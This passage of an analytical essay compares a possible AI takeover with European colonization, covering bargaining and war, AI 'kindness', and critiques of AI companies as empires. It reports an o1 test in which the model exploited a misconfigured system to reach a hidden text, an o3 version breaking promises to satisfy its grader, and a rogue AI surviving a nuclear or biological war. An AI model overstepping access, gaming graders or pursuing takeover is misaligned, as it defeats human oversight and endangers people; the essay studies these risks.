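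The settlers' example supports him up to a point. Suppose the people sell their land for an annual payment, p. The settlers keep 500 − p, which is more than the 350 they would get from conquest if p is below 150. The people would lose a war and end up with nothing, so any payment leaves them better off too. But the settlers won't pay more than 150, even though the land is worth 500 to them, and the payment may be less than the people lived on before. If better weapons cut the cost of conquest to 30, the most the settlers would pay also falls to 30.

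The economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney applied this kind of reasoning to the United States in 1994. According to the International Center for Law & Economics' *Raid or Trade?*, they found that treaties were frequent and battles rare from the founding era until about 1830, after which warfare became the main way of settling disputes. In their model, as The American Conservative explains it, better weapons make fighting easier and therefore more likely, while clear land rights that other tribes recognize make bargaining easier. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* puts the turning point in the 1840s, when the Mexican War led to a standing army. Before then, settlers who wanted land usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on local militias. The army can't be the whole explanation, because the settler population also grew from under 3 million in 1780 to 38 million in 1870.

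Treaties could be coercive too. In *The elasticity of force*, Wood (1992) concluded that the US government used its military superiority to lower the price it paid for Indian land. In the game-theory model of *Settler colonialism coercion and activism* (2020), the settler likewise uses violence to pay less. So even if Barnett is right that AI systems would rather bargain than fight, people could still lose nearly everything through bargaining.

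War can also break out when both sides would prefer a deal. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, gave Barnett the example of an AI faction that thinks it has a 99 per cent chance of winning while people think their own chance is 50 per cent. If the prize is worth 100 and war would do 10 worth of damage to each side, the AI faction expects 89 from fighting and people expect 40. Neither will settle for less, so together they demand 129 out of 100. If people accepted the AI faction's estimate, they would expect to lose 9 by fighting and would take any offer, but the AI faction would leave them at most 11.

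Barnett replied that people already misjudge one another, yet most are not at war at any given time. He did not see why making one side more rational should make war more likely. Wei Dai answered that people have seen many wars between humans and none against AI, so their estimates about a war with AI could be far more mistaken.

Wei Dai thought trust was probably the bigger obstacle. People could not know whether an AI faction that agreed to peace would keep to it once it was stronger. He added that people would by then mostly consume and produce little, and that classes like that have often lost their property or their lives, as landlords did after communist takeovers.

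Native nations had this problem with the United States. In the early 1850s, US officials signed 18 treaties with more than a hundred nations in California. The nations were to give up about 66.5 million acres and keep about 8.5 million. The Senate refused to ratify the treaties, and the nations lost their land without compensation. Even a favourable court ruling might not help. The Supreme Court held in 1832 that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory, but a few years later the army marched the Cherokee west.

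In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein argues that mistaken estimates and unreliable promises are especially likely between people and AI. The abilities of AI systems are hard to measure, their inner workings are hard to interpret, and a sudden improvement could upset any balance that a deal depended on. He suggests better measurement, limits on improvements in capability, AI systems designed to resemble humans, and a role for AI in democratic institutions. Limiting capability addresses the problem of trust most directly, because a side that isn't growing stronger has less reason to break its word later. But giving votes to AI systems that can copy themselves could let them take control of the government without a war.

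In the *Virginia Law Review*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving AI systems legal rights. They argue that present law puts people and AI systems in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, though both would be better off at peace, and that each would therefore try to permanently disempower or destroy the other. Salib and Goldstein would let AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue for harm, as corporations can. The two sides could then make many small trades and would have something to lose from a fight.

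Salib and Goldstein's proposal to let AI systems own property and make contracts would help if trade is otherwise impossible, because an AI that can't own anything has little reason to sell its work. But repeated trade normally keeps the peace partly because a cheated partner can retaliate. If the attacker destroys its partner, it loses only the future trade. If that trade is worth 20 a year and seizing the partner's property is worth 350, the right to make contracts doesn't change the attacker's decision. The proposal is therefore most promising early on, while people still make much that AI systems want and courts can still enforce judgments against those systems.

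### Bees, jellyfish and plankton

A broader version of the optimistic case starts from relations between species. A stronger species usually doesn't wipe out a weaker one. For example, people and the bees that pollinate their crops benefit each other, while people avoid jellyfish and ignore plankton.

These relations protect the weaker species for different reasons. Bees provide a useful service. Jellyfish can hurt swimmers, who find it easier to go around them. Plankton have no bargaining power, and human indifference protects them only as long as nobody wants the resources they depend on. Indifference did not protect the rainforest species whose habitat people turned into farmland.

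An AI would find it hard to overlook humanity the way people overlook many other species. Farms alone cover about a third of the world's land, and an AI could want that land even if it cared nothing about people. Most of the species people ignore are not using anything people want, so their number is weak evidence of how an AI would treat a species that is using something it wants.

People who doubt that AI systems would trade with humans often point out that people do not trade with ants. In *We don't trade with ants*, Grace (2023) thinks this is mainly because ants can't understand an offer. Grace considers the usual explanation, that the strong can take what they want from the weak, broadly wrong. A commenter on *Comparative advantage and AI* added the example of mosquitoes. People would gladly supply them with stored animal blood if they stopped biting, and this would be cheaper than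 eradicating them, but mosquitoes can't make agreements. Humans and AI systems can already talk to each other, so they don't face this obstacle.

Another participant replied that an AI would have to get rid of people only once and could use their land and energy from then on. If supplying mosquitoes with blood takes 1 unit of resources a year and eradicating them takes 20 in total, eradication uses fewer resources after twenty years. This argument would matter more to a patient AI than to one that cared mainly about the near future. Ants that understood instructions would also be useful only until somebody built a better machine of the same size, and a superintelligence might well be able to build a replacement for people.

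### When the people are part of the prize

In his interview with Carl Shulman, Patel raised another reason for sparing a conquered people. He said that colonizers could not kill everyone because the population was a large part of a region's value, and that this would not restrain an AI.

Shulman answered, "That depends", and discussed the risks of fighting and how little it might gain, rather than the value of the people. A lion that attacks its neighbour may die, and if it wins it has removed only one of many competitors. AI factions that coordinated badly might hold back for the same reason. But Shulman thought the threat of mutual destruction would deter a rogue AI less than it deters people, because the AI might not mind losing individual copies. It could start a nuclear war or release a biological weapon as long as a few hidden sites had the equipment to rebuild industry afterwards.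 He called rebuilding from so little a very extreme technological demand, since making computer chips now requires huge supply chains. An AI that still relies on those chains needs the people who work in them.

Patel's premise fits some conquests better than others. Spaniards in Mexico and Peru lived on the tribute and labour of the people they had conquered, whereas settlers in Australia mostly wanted pasture. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* applies the premise to modern countries, whose value lies largely in their people and infrastructure, which an invader would need time and effort to win over or rebuild. It concludes that comparative advantage will lead an AI to trade with people who already have some other protection, but gives no extra security to people who don't.

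*AGI & War* argues that machines that replace labour would strengthen the incentive for conquest. The essay responds to the economist Garett Jones, who had suggested that the survival of weak countries alongside strong ones is evidence against AI catastrophe. The United States could perhaps conquer Mexico, the essay says, but most of what Mexico produces comes from its people, who are hard to control and already willing to trade. Once machines do the work, people would live off their property instead, which is easy to steal. A conqueror could kill the population and replace it with copies of its own AI systems.

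In an invented example, a country produces 100 units a year, 60 from its people's work and 40 from land, mines and buildings. An invader can take the 40 but can't force people to keep working well. War costs the equivalent of 50 a year, so invasion loses 10, while trade gains 10. If machines then do nearly all the work, the share from property rises to 95. With the other numbers unchanged, invasion gains 45 and trade still gains only 10.

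The cost of war might change, because the defenders could have machines too. The argument also applies as much to human governments as to misaligned AI, since a government would face the same temptation once it no longer needed its neighbours' workers. People dealing with a misaligned AI can get the best terms while it still needs them. But if the AI expects to need them for ten years, it has a reason to keep the peace only for that long.

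### The price of a little sunlight

People with nothing to offer or withhold might still survive if leaving them alone took almost no resources. Yudkowsky accepts that Earth is a tiny part of the solar system and calculates how tiny. He imagines a superintelligence surrounding the Sun with collectors (a Dyson sphere) and leaving a hole so that light still reaches Earth.

The hole's share of the Sun's output is the area of Earth's disc divided by the area of a sphere as wide as Earth's orbit. With Earth's radius r and its distance from the Sun d, that is

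πr² / 4πd² = r² / 4d².

Earth has a radius of 6,400 kilometres and is 150 million kilometres from the Sun, so it receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky compares this with asking Bernard Arnault, a businessman then worth $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it but would still say no. Likewise, a superintelligence would give up the sunlight only if it wanted to, and being very wealthy would not make it want to.

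This answers people who rely on the size of the solar system alone, but it assumes that at least one superintelligence would want all the sunlight it could get. Yudkowsky's simplest reason for thinking so is that a company whose AI settled quietly in the woods with one solar panel would consider it a failure and build another. He also cites a test in which OpenAI's o1 had to break into a piece of software to retrieve a hidden text. The software failed to start, so o1 looked around the network, found a badly configured control system, and used it to start a new copy of the software that simply printed the text. This is good evidence of persistence at a set task, but it doesn't show that a system would go on wanting more once it had finished.

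### Slight kindness

Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher, thinks AI systems might want to spare people, if only slightly. He argued this with Nate Soares of MIRI, who shares much of Yudkowsky's view. By kindness Christiano meant giving some fraction of one's resources to helping weak agents get what they want. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Humans care a little about weaker creatures, and would together spend well over a millionth of their resources on what such creatures want.
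2. Humans are the only very intelligent minds anyone has observed.
3. So little kindness costs almost nothing, so neither evolution nor AI training has much reason to remove it.
4. Nobody should therefore be confident that AI systems will have less than a trillionth.

The fractions can be compared with the price of Earth's sunlight.

| Share of the Sun's output given up | Compared with the sunlight that reaches Earth |
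|---|---|
| One millionth | About 2,200 times as much |
| One billionth | About 2.2 times as much |
| One trillionth | About 1/450 as much |

A billionth of the Sun's energy output would be enough to leave Earth as it is. A trillionth would be too little for that, but it is still about 380 terawatts, roughly twenty times as much energy as humanity now uses. People might live on that in artificial surroundings, if the AI built them. Christiano also thought the exact form of an AI's concern could matter a great deal at a trillionth, but that at a billionth people would not have to die.

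These fractions apply to an AI that already has the whole Sun. In its first years it would have little besides Earth, so sparing people would take a much larger share of its resources. Eight billion people living as densely as people in Bangladesh would fill about 4 per cent of the world's land, not counting farmland. Christiano thought that keeping Earth habitable might delay an AI's expansion into space by about a month, which would matter little unless the AI were in a great hurry.

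As Christiano understood it, Yudkowsky argued against expecting AI to be kind because human kindness came from a long series of accidents that machine learning would be very unlikely to repeat. People needed to trade favours, could not keep exact track of debts or kinship, and used their own feelings to predict other people's. Christiano drew the opposite conclusion from this list. If ten separate things made humans kinder, he argued, other minds have probably had ten influences of their own. AI systems learn from the writing of people who are often kind, and training rewards them for treating people well. He did accept that evolution shaped humans before they were very clever, whereas training continues as an AI gets smarter, and that enough training will eventually remove kindness if it is a handicap.

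One species is weak evidence for either view. It makes near-certainty that AI would have no kindness look unreasonable, but it does not justify counting on AI to be kind. Christiano himself gave an AI takeover about a 50 per cent chance of killing billions of people and thought the world should try hard to avoid one. A slightly kind AI could still kill most people in the fighting, or have some other wish that outweighed its kindness.

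The colonizers were human and certainly had some kindness, yet they took the land, which was most of what they had come for. In the invented example, leaving it alone would have meant giving up 350 units a year, and a person who would not make that sacrifice might still give up a billionth of a fortune. The colonial record is good evidence that slight kindness does not prevent wrongs when avoiding them requires a large sacrifice, but it is much weaker evidence about how a very rich AI would treat people whom it could spare with almost no sacrifice.

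### Care that people would hate

Soares mainly objected that an AI could care about people in many ways, few of which would give them a life they wanted. It might grant wishes to people who were not wise enough to use them safely. If it tried to satisfy a baby's preferences, it would have to decide whether the baby should grow up. Soares also doubted that humans were kind in Christiano's sense. He guessed that humans who met a young alien civilization would teach it the meaning of friendship rather than give it what it wanted.

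Christiano thought this made ordinary decency sound harder than it is, because most people who tried to help a creature and found that it hated the help would stop and try something else. As a result, Soares came to think it somewhat more likely that an AI would keep people alive and change them to suit itself instead of killing them.

The closest colonial parallel is the boarding schools Lobo described, which took Indigenous children to replace their culture. The people who ran them could say they were acting for the children's good, and could carry on when the children and their families objected. The kind of decency Christiano has in mind includes listening to such objections. Colonial officials could understand them but often did not listen, so intelligence alone would not make an AI listen.

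In the interview with Patel, Shulman similarly distinguished protecting a species from looking after its members. Patel had suggested people might one day live like an endangered species, with habitats and laws against killing them. Shulman thought this would be worse than having a guardian of doubtful honesty. Conservationists do not try to give wild animals what they want, which is often more food or easier access to mates. An aligned assistant, by contrast, would explain the choices and act on people's preferences, much as scientific advisers do for a president who doesn't know their fields.

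One participant in the discussion of Christiano's argument asked why an AI with a trillionth of kindness should not also have a trillionth of some uglier human trait, such as enjoying an enemy's suffering or holding arbitrary power. Christiano agreed that an AI might care about people in ways that conflicted with their own wishes, but he thought spite much less likely in AI than in humans because he saw no benefit from it during training. The participant suggested that spite might benefit a system trained by competing with other AI systems.

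### Whether the condemnation of colonialism is a reason for hope

A LessWrong user asks whether moral change since colonization should make people more hopeful about AI. Most societies now condemn colonialism and have given up practices such as the confiscation of land in Algeria. The user asks whether an AI with the same ethics would therefore be unlikely to disempower humanity, and whether such ethics are stable.

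An AI that shared this condemnation would probably not do so. But it would already have one of the values that alignment researchers are trying to give it, so the hope assumes much of what they have yet to achieve. Today's models were trained on a lot of writing against colonialism and can explain what was wrong with it. The version of OpenAI's o3 that broke its promises also understood that the company's leadership wanted honesty.

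The timing of the moral change is discouraging too. People in the United States and Australia came to condemn the taking of land mostly after their countries had finished taking it, and they have given little of it back. Algeria did recover its land, but France left only in 1962, after nearly eight years of war. People could not fight such a war after an AI takeover, which is irreversible by definition. Even if AI systems came to regret what they had done a century later, they could not help anyone they had killed.

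Whether the ethics are stable depends on what produced them. In the discussion of Dung's paper, Barnett was unsure why the present century has been relatively peaceful. He listed greater wealth, dependence on trade, older populations and votes for women as possible reasons, but had little confidence in any of them. If people became less violent because war got more expensive, their restraint might not last once machines made conquest less expensive. Wei Dai thought that empathy must also be part of the reason, and that without it there would be more wars now and would have been more in the past.

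Moral objections may help before a conquest is complete. In the model of *Settler colonialism coercion and activism*, activism on behalf of Indigenous peoples reduces the violence the settler state uses and raises what it pays for land, and can do so even if the state never becomes kinder. In an AI takeover, human protest might have little effect, and people would need some of the AI systems to object on their behalf while the others could still be pressured.

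## Companies and states as the colonizers

The journalist Karen Hao and a number of scholars keep the comparison with colonial rule, but their colonizers are the firms and states that build AI, and their colonized are the people whose data, labour, land and languages go into it. These companies can't always ignore human protest, though an AI system that had taken over might. Hao told The Intercept (2026) that protests had blocked data centre projects worth more than $60 billion.

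Pope Leo XIV has also used the comparison this way, warning Catholic legislators that AI risked becoming a tool of "economic colonialism", as Gioino (2026) reported in *Pope Leo XIV on AI's new 'form of domination'*. His warning implies that someone would be using AI to colonize, whereas Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt likened AI itself to the conquistadors.

### What survives colonialism

Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020) gave this view its main scholarly statement in *Decolonial AI*. Two of the three worked at the AI company DeepMind. They describe historical colonialism as the seizure of territory, the exploitation of nature and labour, and direct control of other societies. They use "coloniality" to mean the pattern of power between those who gained and those who lost, which continues after colonialism ends. They suggest that technology corporations could count as metropoles, or centres of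 power, with consumers and civil society at the periphery. They also warn that careless use of this model reduces people's lives to crude pairs such as "West and the rest".

Kokotajlo reasons from a past conquest to AI takeover, a separate event that might resemble it. Mohamed and colleagues claim that colonial history is still going on, so they have to show that colonial rule helped cause what AI companies do now, not just that the two are similar.

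Their evidence for this is uneven. Much of the work of labelling data for AI goes to poorly paid people in former colonies. The connection to colonialism is easy to see in Kenya, because companies want people who can label English text, and English is an official language there as a result of British rule. It is harder to see in Venezuela. MIT Technology Review's *Artificial intelligence is creating a new colonial world order* (2022) reports that labelling firms found desperate workers there during an economic crisis, but that crisis was caused more by oil prices and recent governments than by Spanish rule. Mohamed and colleagues also mention labelling by prisoners, and one firm that used prisoners was in Finland. Companies seem to look for cheap labour wherever they can find it, and colonial history is one of several reasons it is cheap.

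Another of their examples is the testing of software on people with little legal protection. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica tried out its tools on elections in Nigeria in 2015 and Kenya in 2017, intending to use them later in the United States and Britain. It chose those countries partly because their data protection laws were weaker. Mohamed and colleagues ask why this drew international attention only after Western democracies were affected. The question also matters for AI takeover, because people may be counting on early accidents to warn them about dangerous AI, and the first ones may happen in places that powerful governments are not watching.

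Mohamed and colleagues also discuss a US healthcare algorithm that chose patients for extra care. It used each patient's medical spending to estimate need, so it rejected Black patients more often than white ones. They treat this as a case of software carrying on old inequalities. An alignment researcher could use the same case to show how a system goes wrong when it pursues a poor substitute for what people want, although this algorithm, like Facebook's, could not resist correction.

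### Hao's empires

In her 2022 introduction to a series on AI colonialism for MIT Technology Review, Hao wrote that saying the AI industry was repeating colonial violence would diminish the depth of past traumas. She also wrote that the industry does not try to capture land as the conquistadors did, though the same desire for profit drives it to expand. By 2026 she listed land among the things AI companies accumulate, along with capital, energy, water and data.

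Hao told The Intercept that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, aims to build 250 gigawatts of data centres by 2033 at a cost of about $10 trillion. They would need about 45 times as much power as New York City, which uses 5.5 gigawatts on average. Protesters had blocked projects worth 0.6 per cent of the planned $10 trillion.

In her book *Empire of AI* (2025), Hao draws four parallels between AI companies and empires:

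- They take what is not theirs. Companies train models on writers' work and people's personal photographs without credit or payment.
- They underpay the people whose work makes them rich.
- They control information. Companies employ or fund most AI researchers, and Hao says they censor inconvenient findings.
- They claim to be the good empire, on a civilizing mission, which has to beat an evil one. For OpenAI the evil empire was once Google, and for Silicon Valley it is now China.

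The comparison with colonists taking land fits companies' use of data less well than their use of water and electricity. A settler who takes a family's farm leaves them without it, but a photographer whose pictures a company copies still has the pictures, though perhaps fewer customers. The water and electricity that a data centre uses, like seized land, are not available to its neighbours.

Hao's best-known example of this contained a serious error. It concerned a data centre that Google proposed during a long drought in Cerrillos, near Santiago in Chile. She told Hendrix (2025), in *Decolonizing the Future*, that it would use more than a thousand times as much water as the residents. After a reader, Andy Masley, questioned the figure, Hao (2025) found that a government document had mislabelled the residents' use as litres instead of cubic metres. The original figure implied that each of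 the 88,000 residents used less than a glass of water a day. With the right units, the residents used 5.10 billion litres a year and the data centre could use up to 5.33 billion, about 1.05 times as much. Even so, a single building that might need as much water as a whole town is good evidence of competition over a scarce resource.

Hao interviewed Mophat Okinyi, a Kenyan who worked for a contractor that OpenAI hired to help filter its models' output. His quota was 15,000 pieces of sexual content a month, and the work did him lasting harm. Hao sees only an ideological reason for paying such workers about $2 an hour while researchers earn millions. Scarcity explains much of the gap, since far more people can sort text than can design a model, but it does not excuse leaving workers to bear the psychological harm. Okinyi could legally quit, unlike the people whom Spanish colonists forced to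 work, though poverty can make it hard to use that freedom.

Her claim about censorship goes too far. OpenAI worked with Apollo Research on the study in which a version of its o3 model broke promises to satisfy its grader, and the results were unflattering. But companies still decide which outsiders can study their unreleased models, which gives them much influence over what the public learns.

Hao told Hendrix that the alliance between AI companies and the US government has a precedent in the East India Company. The British state backed the Company and eventually took over its possessions. This history fits Hao's argument better than James Miller's argument about AI managers, because she compares AI companies with another company and doesn't have to assume anything about machines' motives. She exaggerates when she says that the Company ruled for a couple of hundred years, since it took over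 the revenues of Bengal in 1765 and lost power to the Crown in 1858. Parliament first passed a law to regulate the Company in 1773, but the Company ruled for another 85 years, partly because Britain was profiting too.

### The word "frontier"

AI companies call their most advanced systems frontier models. *How the "Frontier" Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI*, a 2024 essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders on the blog Schneier on Security, argues that the word has a dangerous history. In the United States, the idea of a frontier provided a "permission structure" for exploitation, a story that made taking things seem acceptable. In 1893, the historian Frederick Jackson Turner used westward expansion to explain the American character. From the 1980s, historians such as Patricia Nelson Limerick argued that settlers had used the frontier to justify subjugating other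 people.

Schneier and Sanders compare AI companies to the miners of the California gold rush, who trespassed on public land and still managed to claim the minerals they found. The companies likewise trained models on copyrighted work before any court had decided whether they could. Schneier and Sanders wrote that the companies had faced no significant penalties for this, but that is no longer true, because in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion for downloading pirated books. The gold-rush comparison still partly holds, because the judge in that case had also ruled that training a model on books was fair use, which let Anthropic keep most of what it wanted.

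It is less clear that the word "frontier" itself does harm. Companies would probably have copied the same books even if they had called their models "advanced". People who want to restrain AI also use the term, and California's 2025 law on "frontier" AI models imposes safety duties on their developers. Schneier and Sanders are more persuasive about remedies, such as decent conditions for data workers, publicly run AI models and wider sharing of profits.

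### Intelligence as a claim to rule

Hao also objects to the idea of superintelligence. She told The Intercept that scientists have no agreed definition of human intelligence, and that much of the effort to measure it came from a desire to prove some races superior. Stephen Cave, a philosopher at Cambridge, uses this history to explain why people fear AI. He argues in *The Problem with Intelligence* that people have long used the concept to justify hierarchies, including patriarchy and colonial rule. In a talk reported by CSaP, a Cambridge policy centre, he traced the high value placed on thinking back to Plato and Aristotle.

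His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An influential Western tradition held that the more intelligent should rule the less intelligent.
2. Colonizers called the peoples they conquered less intelligent, and so presented their own rule as natural.
3. People brought up in this tradition expect intelligence and domination to go together.
4. When they imagine a machine more intelligent than they are, they therefore expect it to dominate them.

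The heading of Cave's essay *Intelligence* reads "No wonder we fear super-smart robots". Steven Pinker similarly blamed this fear on the old ranking of creatures from lowest to highest.

Cave may well be right about where the fear comes from, but that does not settle whether it is justified. If someone worries about a lump because a parent died of cancer, a doctor still has to examine it. If people in this tradition would fear intelligent machines whether or not the machines were dangerous, their fear is not evidence of either danger or safety.

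The colonial doctrine also combined two claims, that superior intelligence gives a right to rule and that it gives the ability to rule. Writers who warn of AI takeover need only the second. Cave's history can still weaken their argument, because European conquerors had an interest in crediting their intelligence for victories that owed a great deal to smallpox, ships and Indigenous allies. Readers who take the conquests as proof of what intelligence can do may be repeating the conquerors' own account.

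The lack of an agreed definition is a weaker objection. An AI system that could outplan governments and break into their computers would be dangerous even if psychologists disagreed about what "intelligence" means. Hao has also cited a 2025 survey in which three-quarters of AI researchers doubted that the field was on the path to artificial general intelligence, but AI has advanced a great deal since then. She calls belief in such systems quasi-religious, but a forecast can inspire quasi-religious awe and still be correct. Cave wrote in a review called *AI vs IQ* that he "used to be a sceptic" about the singularity, the idea that machines will soon become unimaginably intelligent, largely because of such awe.

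### What Indigenous scholars ask about AI

Cave's explanation concerns the heirs of the colonizers, but descendants of colonized peoples also worry about AI. At a meeting of cultural and technological experts in New Zealand, the Māori scholar Rangi Matamua asked whether AI was a new revolution or "the new colonizer for Indigenous peoples". Hēmi Whaanga, another Māori scholar, discusses the question in an essay republished as the Stanford Humanities Center's *AI*.

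Whaanga is mainly concerned with language and knowledge. At least half of the world's languages may face extinction by the end of the century, many of them Indigenous, and he asks whether AI will speed up the loss. He quotes the Kenyan writer Ngũgĩ wa Thiong'o, who argued that economic and political control "can never be complete or effective without mental control". An extract from *Empire of AI* in the Whiting Foundation's *Karen Hao* suggests how AI might speed up the loss of languages. Only a few languages have enough text online to train a large model well. As these models become part of everyday services, speakers of other languages have more reason to switch to English.

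Whaanga doesn't discuss whether AI systems could take control of humanity, and when he asks if an intelligence could "be used to" colonize someone, he allows that a human might be the one using it. But Ngũgĩ's point also applies to a gradual takeover, because people who relied on AI systems for their news, schooling and advice might not see the takeover as a loss. Whaanga leaves Matamua's question open. He wants Indigenous people to help set the rules for AI, since international codes of AI ethics rarely mention their rights.

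Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station, is one example of such control. It had a large archive of elders speaking te reo Māori but too few fluent speakers with time to transcribe it, so it built its own speech recognition tool. Hao told the AI Now Institute that the station consulted its community throughout and refused to give the data to large technology companies. Its leaders, Keoni Mahelona and Peter-Lucas Jones, say that colonizers took their land and tried to sell it back, and companies are now doing the same with their data.

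In *Making Kin with the Machines* (2018), Jason Edward Lewis, Noelani Arista, Archer Pechawis and Suzanne Kite draw on Hawaiian, Cree and Lakota thought to ask how people might treat AI as kin, in a relationship of mutual respect, instead of as a tool or a slave. They are writing about the obligations of kinship. Robin Hanson also calls AIs family, but he means that they inherit human behaviour. Mutual obligations would protect people from an AI takeover only if the machines honoured them too.

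### Our own data as the wind

Lobo's *The Silicon Conquistadors* combines the two versions of the comparison. As in the takeover version, AI is the conqueror and all of humanity is at risk, but the ships of AI approach humanity's shores "powered by the winds of our own aggregate data". Lobo also describes the companies as new sovereigns that draw power away from governments and depend on underpaid data workers in countries such as Kenya and Colombia.

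The image makes Hao's complaint relevant to takeover. People can sometimes withhold data, unlike the wind. Hao points to artists who alter their pictures so that models trained on them perform worse, and to writers who sue. Neither tactic will do much about models that companies have already trained.

Lobo expects AI to find human helpers. He compares them to Malintzin, or La Malinche, who interpreted for Cortés, and to Urban, a Hungarian gunmaker who built the Ottomans a cannon for the siege of Constantinople in 1453 after the Byzantine emperor turned down his services. Malintzin is an unfair example of the "unscrupulous individuals" Lobo has in mind, because she had been a slave and owed the Mexica no loyalty. Urban fits better because he sold a powerful weapon to whoever would pay for it.

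Lobo cites the Valladolid debate to show that people could still stop AI development. Around 1550, the Spanish king ordered a pause in his subjects' conquests while scholars argued over whether they were just. Lobo thinks humanity should hold a similar debate about AI, and notes that people today, unlike the Indigenous peoples of the Americas, have the power to pause what threatens them. The Valladolid pause, however, came from the colonizing side. With AI, that side is the companies and the governments that license and fund them, so Lobo's proposal depends on those whom Hao calls empires.

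He also briefly reverses the roles, with humans as the colonizers, and asks whether an AI escaping human control might see itself as a colonized people seeking self-determination. This view would make it harder to say that every loss of human control is a wrong, although an AI's claim to freedom would not entitle it to rule over people.

### Where the two versions compete

Someone who writes about AI takeover could accept almost everything Hao reports, since companies can do real harm now and AI systems could still take over later. The companies' conduct might even make a takeover more likely. A company that imposes the burdens of its data centres on their neighbours may be equally willing to expose others to the risks of a badly tested model, and a race between self-described good empires leaves less time for testing.

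Some remedies would serve both groups. Hao wants companies to stop building ever larger general models and to make small, specialized ones, which she compares to building bicycles instead of rockets. Such models, like a speech recognition tool for te reo Māori, would not pose a takeover risk. Other remedies could help one group and work against the other. Schneier and Sanders want universal access to publicly governed foundation models, which any person or company could build on. This would weaken the companies' hold on AI, but if the models were powerful enough to be dangerous, many more people could misuse them or lose control of them.

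The two versions also compete for attention. Mohamed and colleagues criticized early guidelines such as the Asilomar principles of 2017 for focusing on autonomous weapons and the safety of artificial general intelligence. They called both issues critical but objected that the guidelines ignored who would suffer first, which for weapons meant people in the conflict zones of developing countries. Officials who spend time on extinction have less time for data workers' pay. But public alarm about one danger can make people more willing to regulate the whole industry.

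In her interview with the AI Now Institute, Hao said that fears of AI going rogue support the companies' claim that they need "supreme control" over the technology, since a bad actor might otherwise destroy humanity with it. Elon Musk's record gives some grounds for suspicion. In 2023 he signed a public letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, and founded an AI company the same year. According to Hao, its supercomputer in Memphis runs on 35 methane gas turbines that pollute the air of a community that has long faced environmental racism. But the fear of takeover does not have to help companies. Yudkowsky and Soares share it and want an international ban on building superintelligence, which would leave no company in control of it.

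The sharpest conflict is over responsibility. In Hao's version, people can sue executives and vote out officials. A sentence such as "AI takes over" has no human subject, so it can obscure the role of the people who built and sold the system. Cortés had no permission to conquer Mexico, yet in 1522 Charles V made him its governor, and the Crown kept what he had won. A company could likewise profit when its system goes beyond its instructions and blame the system when somebody gets hurt. Laws that made developers pay for such harm would remove that excuse, and both groups have reason to want them, although no court could collect the money after a takeover.

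## Whether the comparison makes readers too hopeful or too fearful

The comparison with European colonization may make readers too fearful, because it draws on a few famous disasters, or too hopeful, because most conquered peoples still have descendants and many have their countries back. A reader can make both mistakes at once, because a small force may be less likely to win than the story of Cortés suggests, and the losers could fare worse under AI than they did in Mexico.

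### What kept conquered peoples alive

Colonial rulers usually needed their subjects' labour and shared their biology. They needed the same air and water, so they could not make a country uninhabitable for its people without making it uninhabitable for themselves. Many of them had children there. Garcilaso de la Vega, who wrote one of the best-known histories of the Incas, was the son of a Spanish captain and an Inca noblewoman. AI systems need electricity and cooling, but not breathable air.

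The rulers were also few and far from home. Around 1900, fewer than 200,000 Europeans lived in India among almost 300 million people, so British rule depended on Indian soldiers, clerks and policemen. Gandhi exploited this dependence in his campaigns by asking Indians to stop co-operating. An AI that could copy itself and run its own machines would not need such help, but a new AI without robots might depend on people at least as much as the British did.

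Some colonizers gave up territory under public pressure. Leopold II of Belgium ran the Congo Free State as his private property from 1885, and his agents took hostages and killed people to make villages gather rubber. Missionaries' photographs and a British consul's report turned opinion in Europe and America against him, and in 1908 he handed the territory to the Belgian state. The pressure worked because he depended on people whom the photographs could shock. Other colonizers left because they ran out of money or patience. Britain left India in 1947, deep in debt after a world war, but an AI system would not have to satisfy voters or pay for a distant garrison.

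The record also looks more hopeful than it should because the peoples who survived are easier to remember. Shanawdithit, usually described as the last of the Beothuk of Newfoundland, died in 1829. Settlers had killed some of her people and tuberculosis had killed others. But much of the harm came from fishermen and settlers occupying the coast where the Beothuk got their food, which they could do without wishing to destroy anyone.

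### Differences that push each way

The charge that the comparison is too frightening also has good support. Its best-known cases are colonizers' victories, epidemics caused many of the deaths in the Americas, and no conquered people had designed its conquerors, whereas people design AI systems.

But refuting an analogy does not show that its subject is safe. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a catalogue of speakers' arguments about AI risk, includes one speaker who rejected the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. The speaker concluded that the fatalism it encourages is unwarranted and that measured optimism is justified. Rejecting fatalism is reasonable if the comparison was the only reason for it. Optimism needs separate evidence, because rejecting the comparison only removes a reason for fear.

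The table lists the main differences between European colonization and AI takeover. "Too hopeful" means that a reader who overlooks the difference will think AI is safer than it is, and "too fearful" means that the reader will think AI is more dangerous than it is.

| Difference | Claim it affects | Effect of overlooking it | What this assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conquerors needed workers, and an AI might not | Taking, life afterwards | Too hopeful | Machines can do nearly all human work |
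| Conquerors needed the same air, water and food as their subjects | Life afterwards | Too hopeful | The AI wants something that would damage the environment |
| Conquerors were few, and software can copy itself | Takeover, life afterwards | Too hopeful | The copies can get enough computers and stay on the same side |
| People could shame or outlast conquerors | Life afterwards | Too hopeful | The AI keeps its aims and doesn't care about human opinion |
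| Conquerors were no more intelligent than the conquered | Takeover | Too hopeful | Intelligence can make up for a lack of soldiers and equipment |
| Epidemics weakened the American empires | Takeover | Too fearful | An AI could not cause or exploit a similar disaster |
| People build and train AI | All three | Too fearful | They can tell what it wants and correct it in time |
| AI runs on machines that people own | Takeover | Too fearful | People notice the danger and agree to switch the machines off |
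| Governments can now warn one another within minutes | Takeover | Too fearful | They believe the warning and act together |

Each entry in the third column depends on the assumption beside it, so readers cannot determine whether the comparison is too hopeful or too fearful overall by counting the rows. Most of these assumptions are about AI systems and modern governments, so further study of Mexico's history will not settle them.

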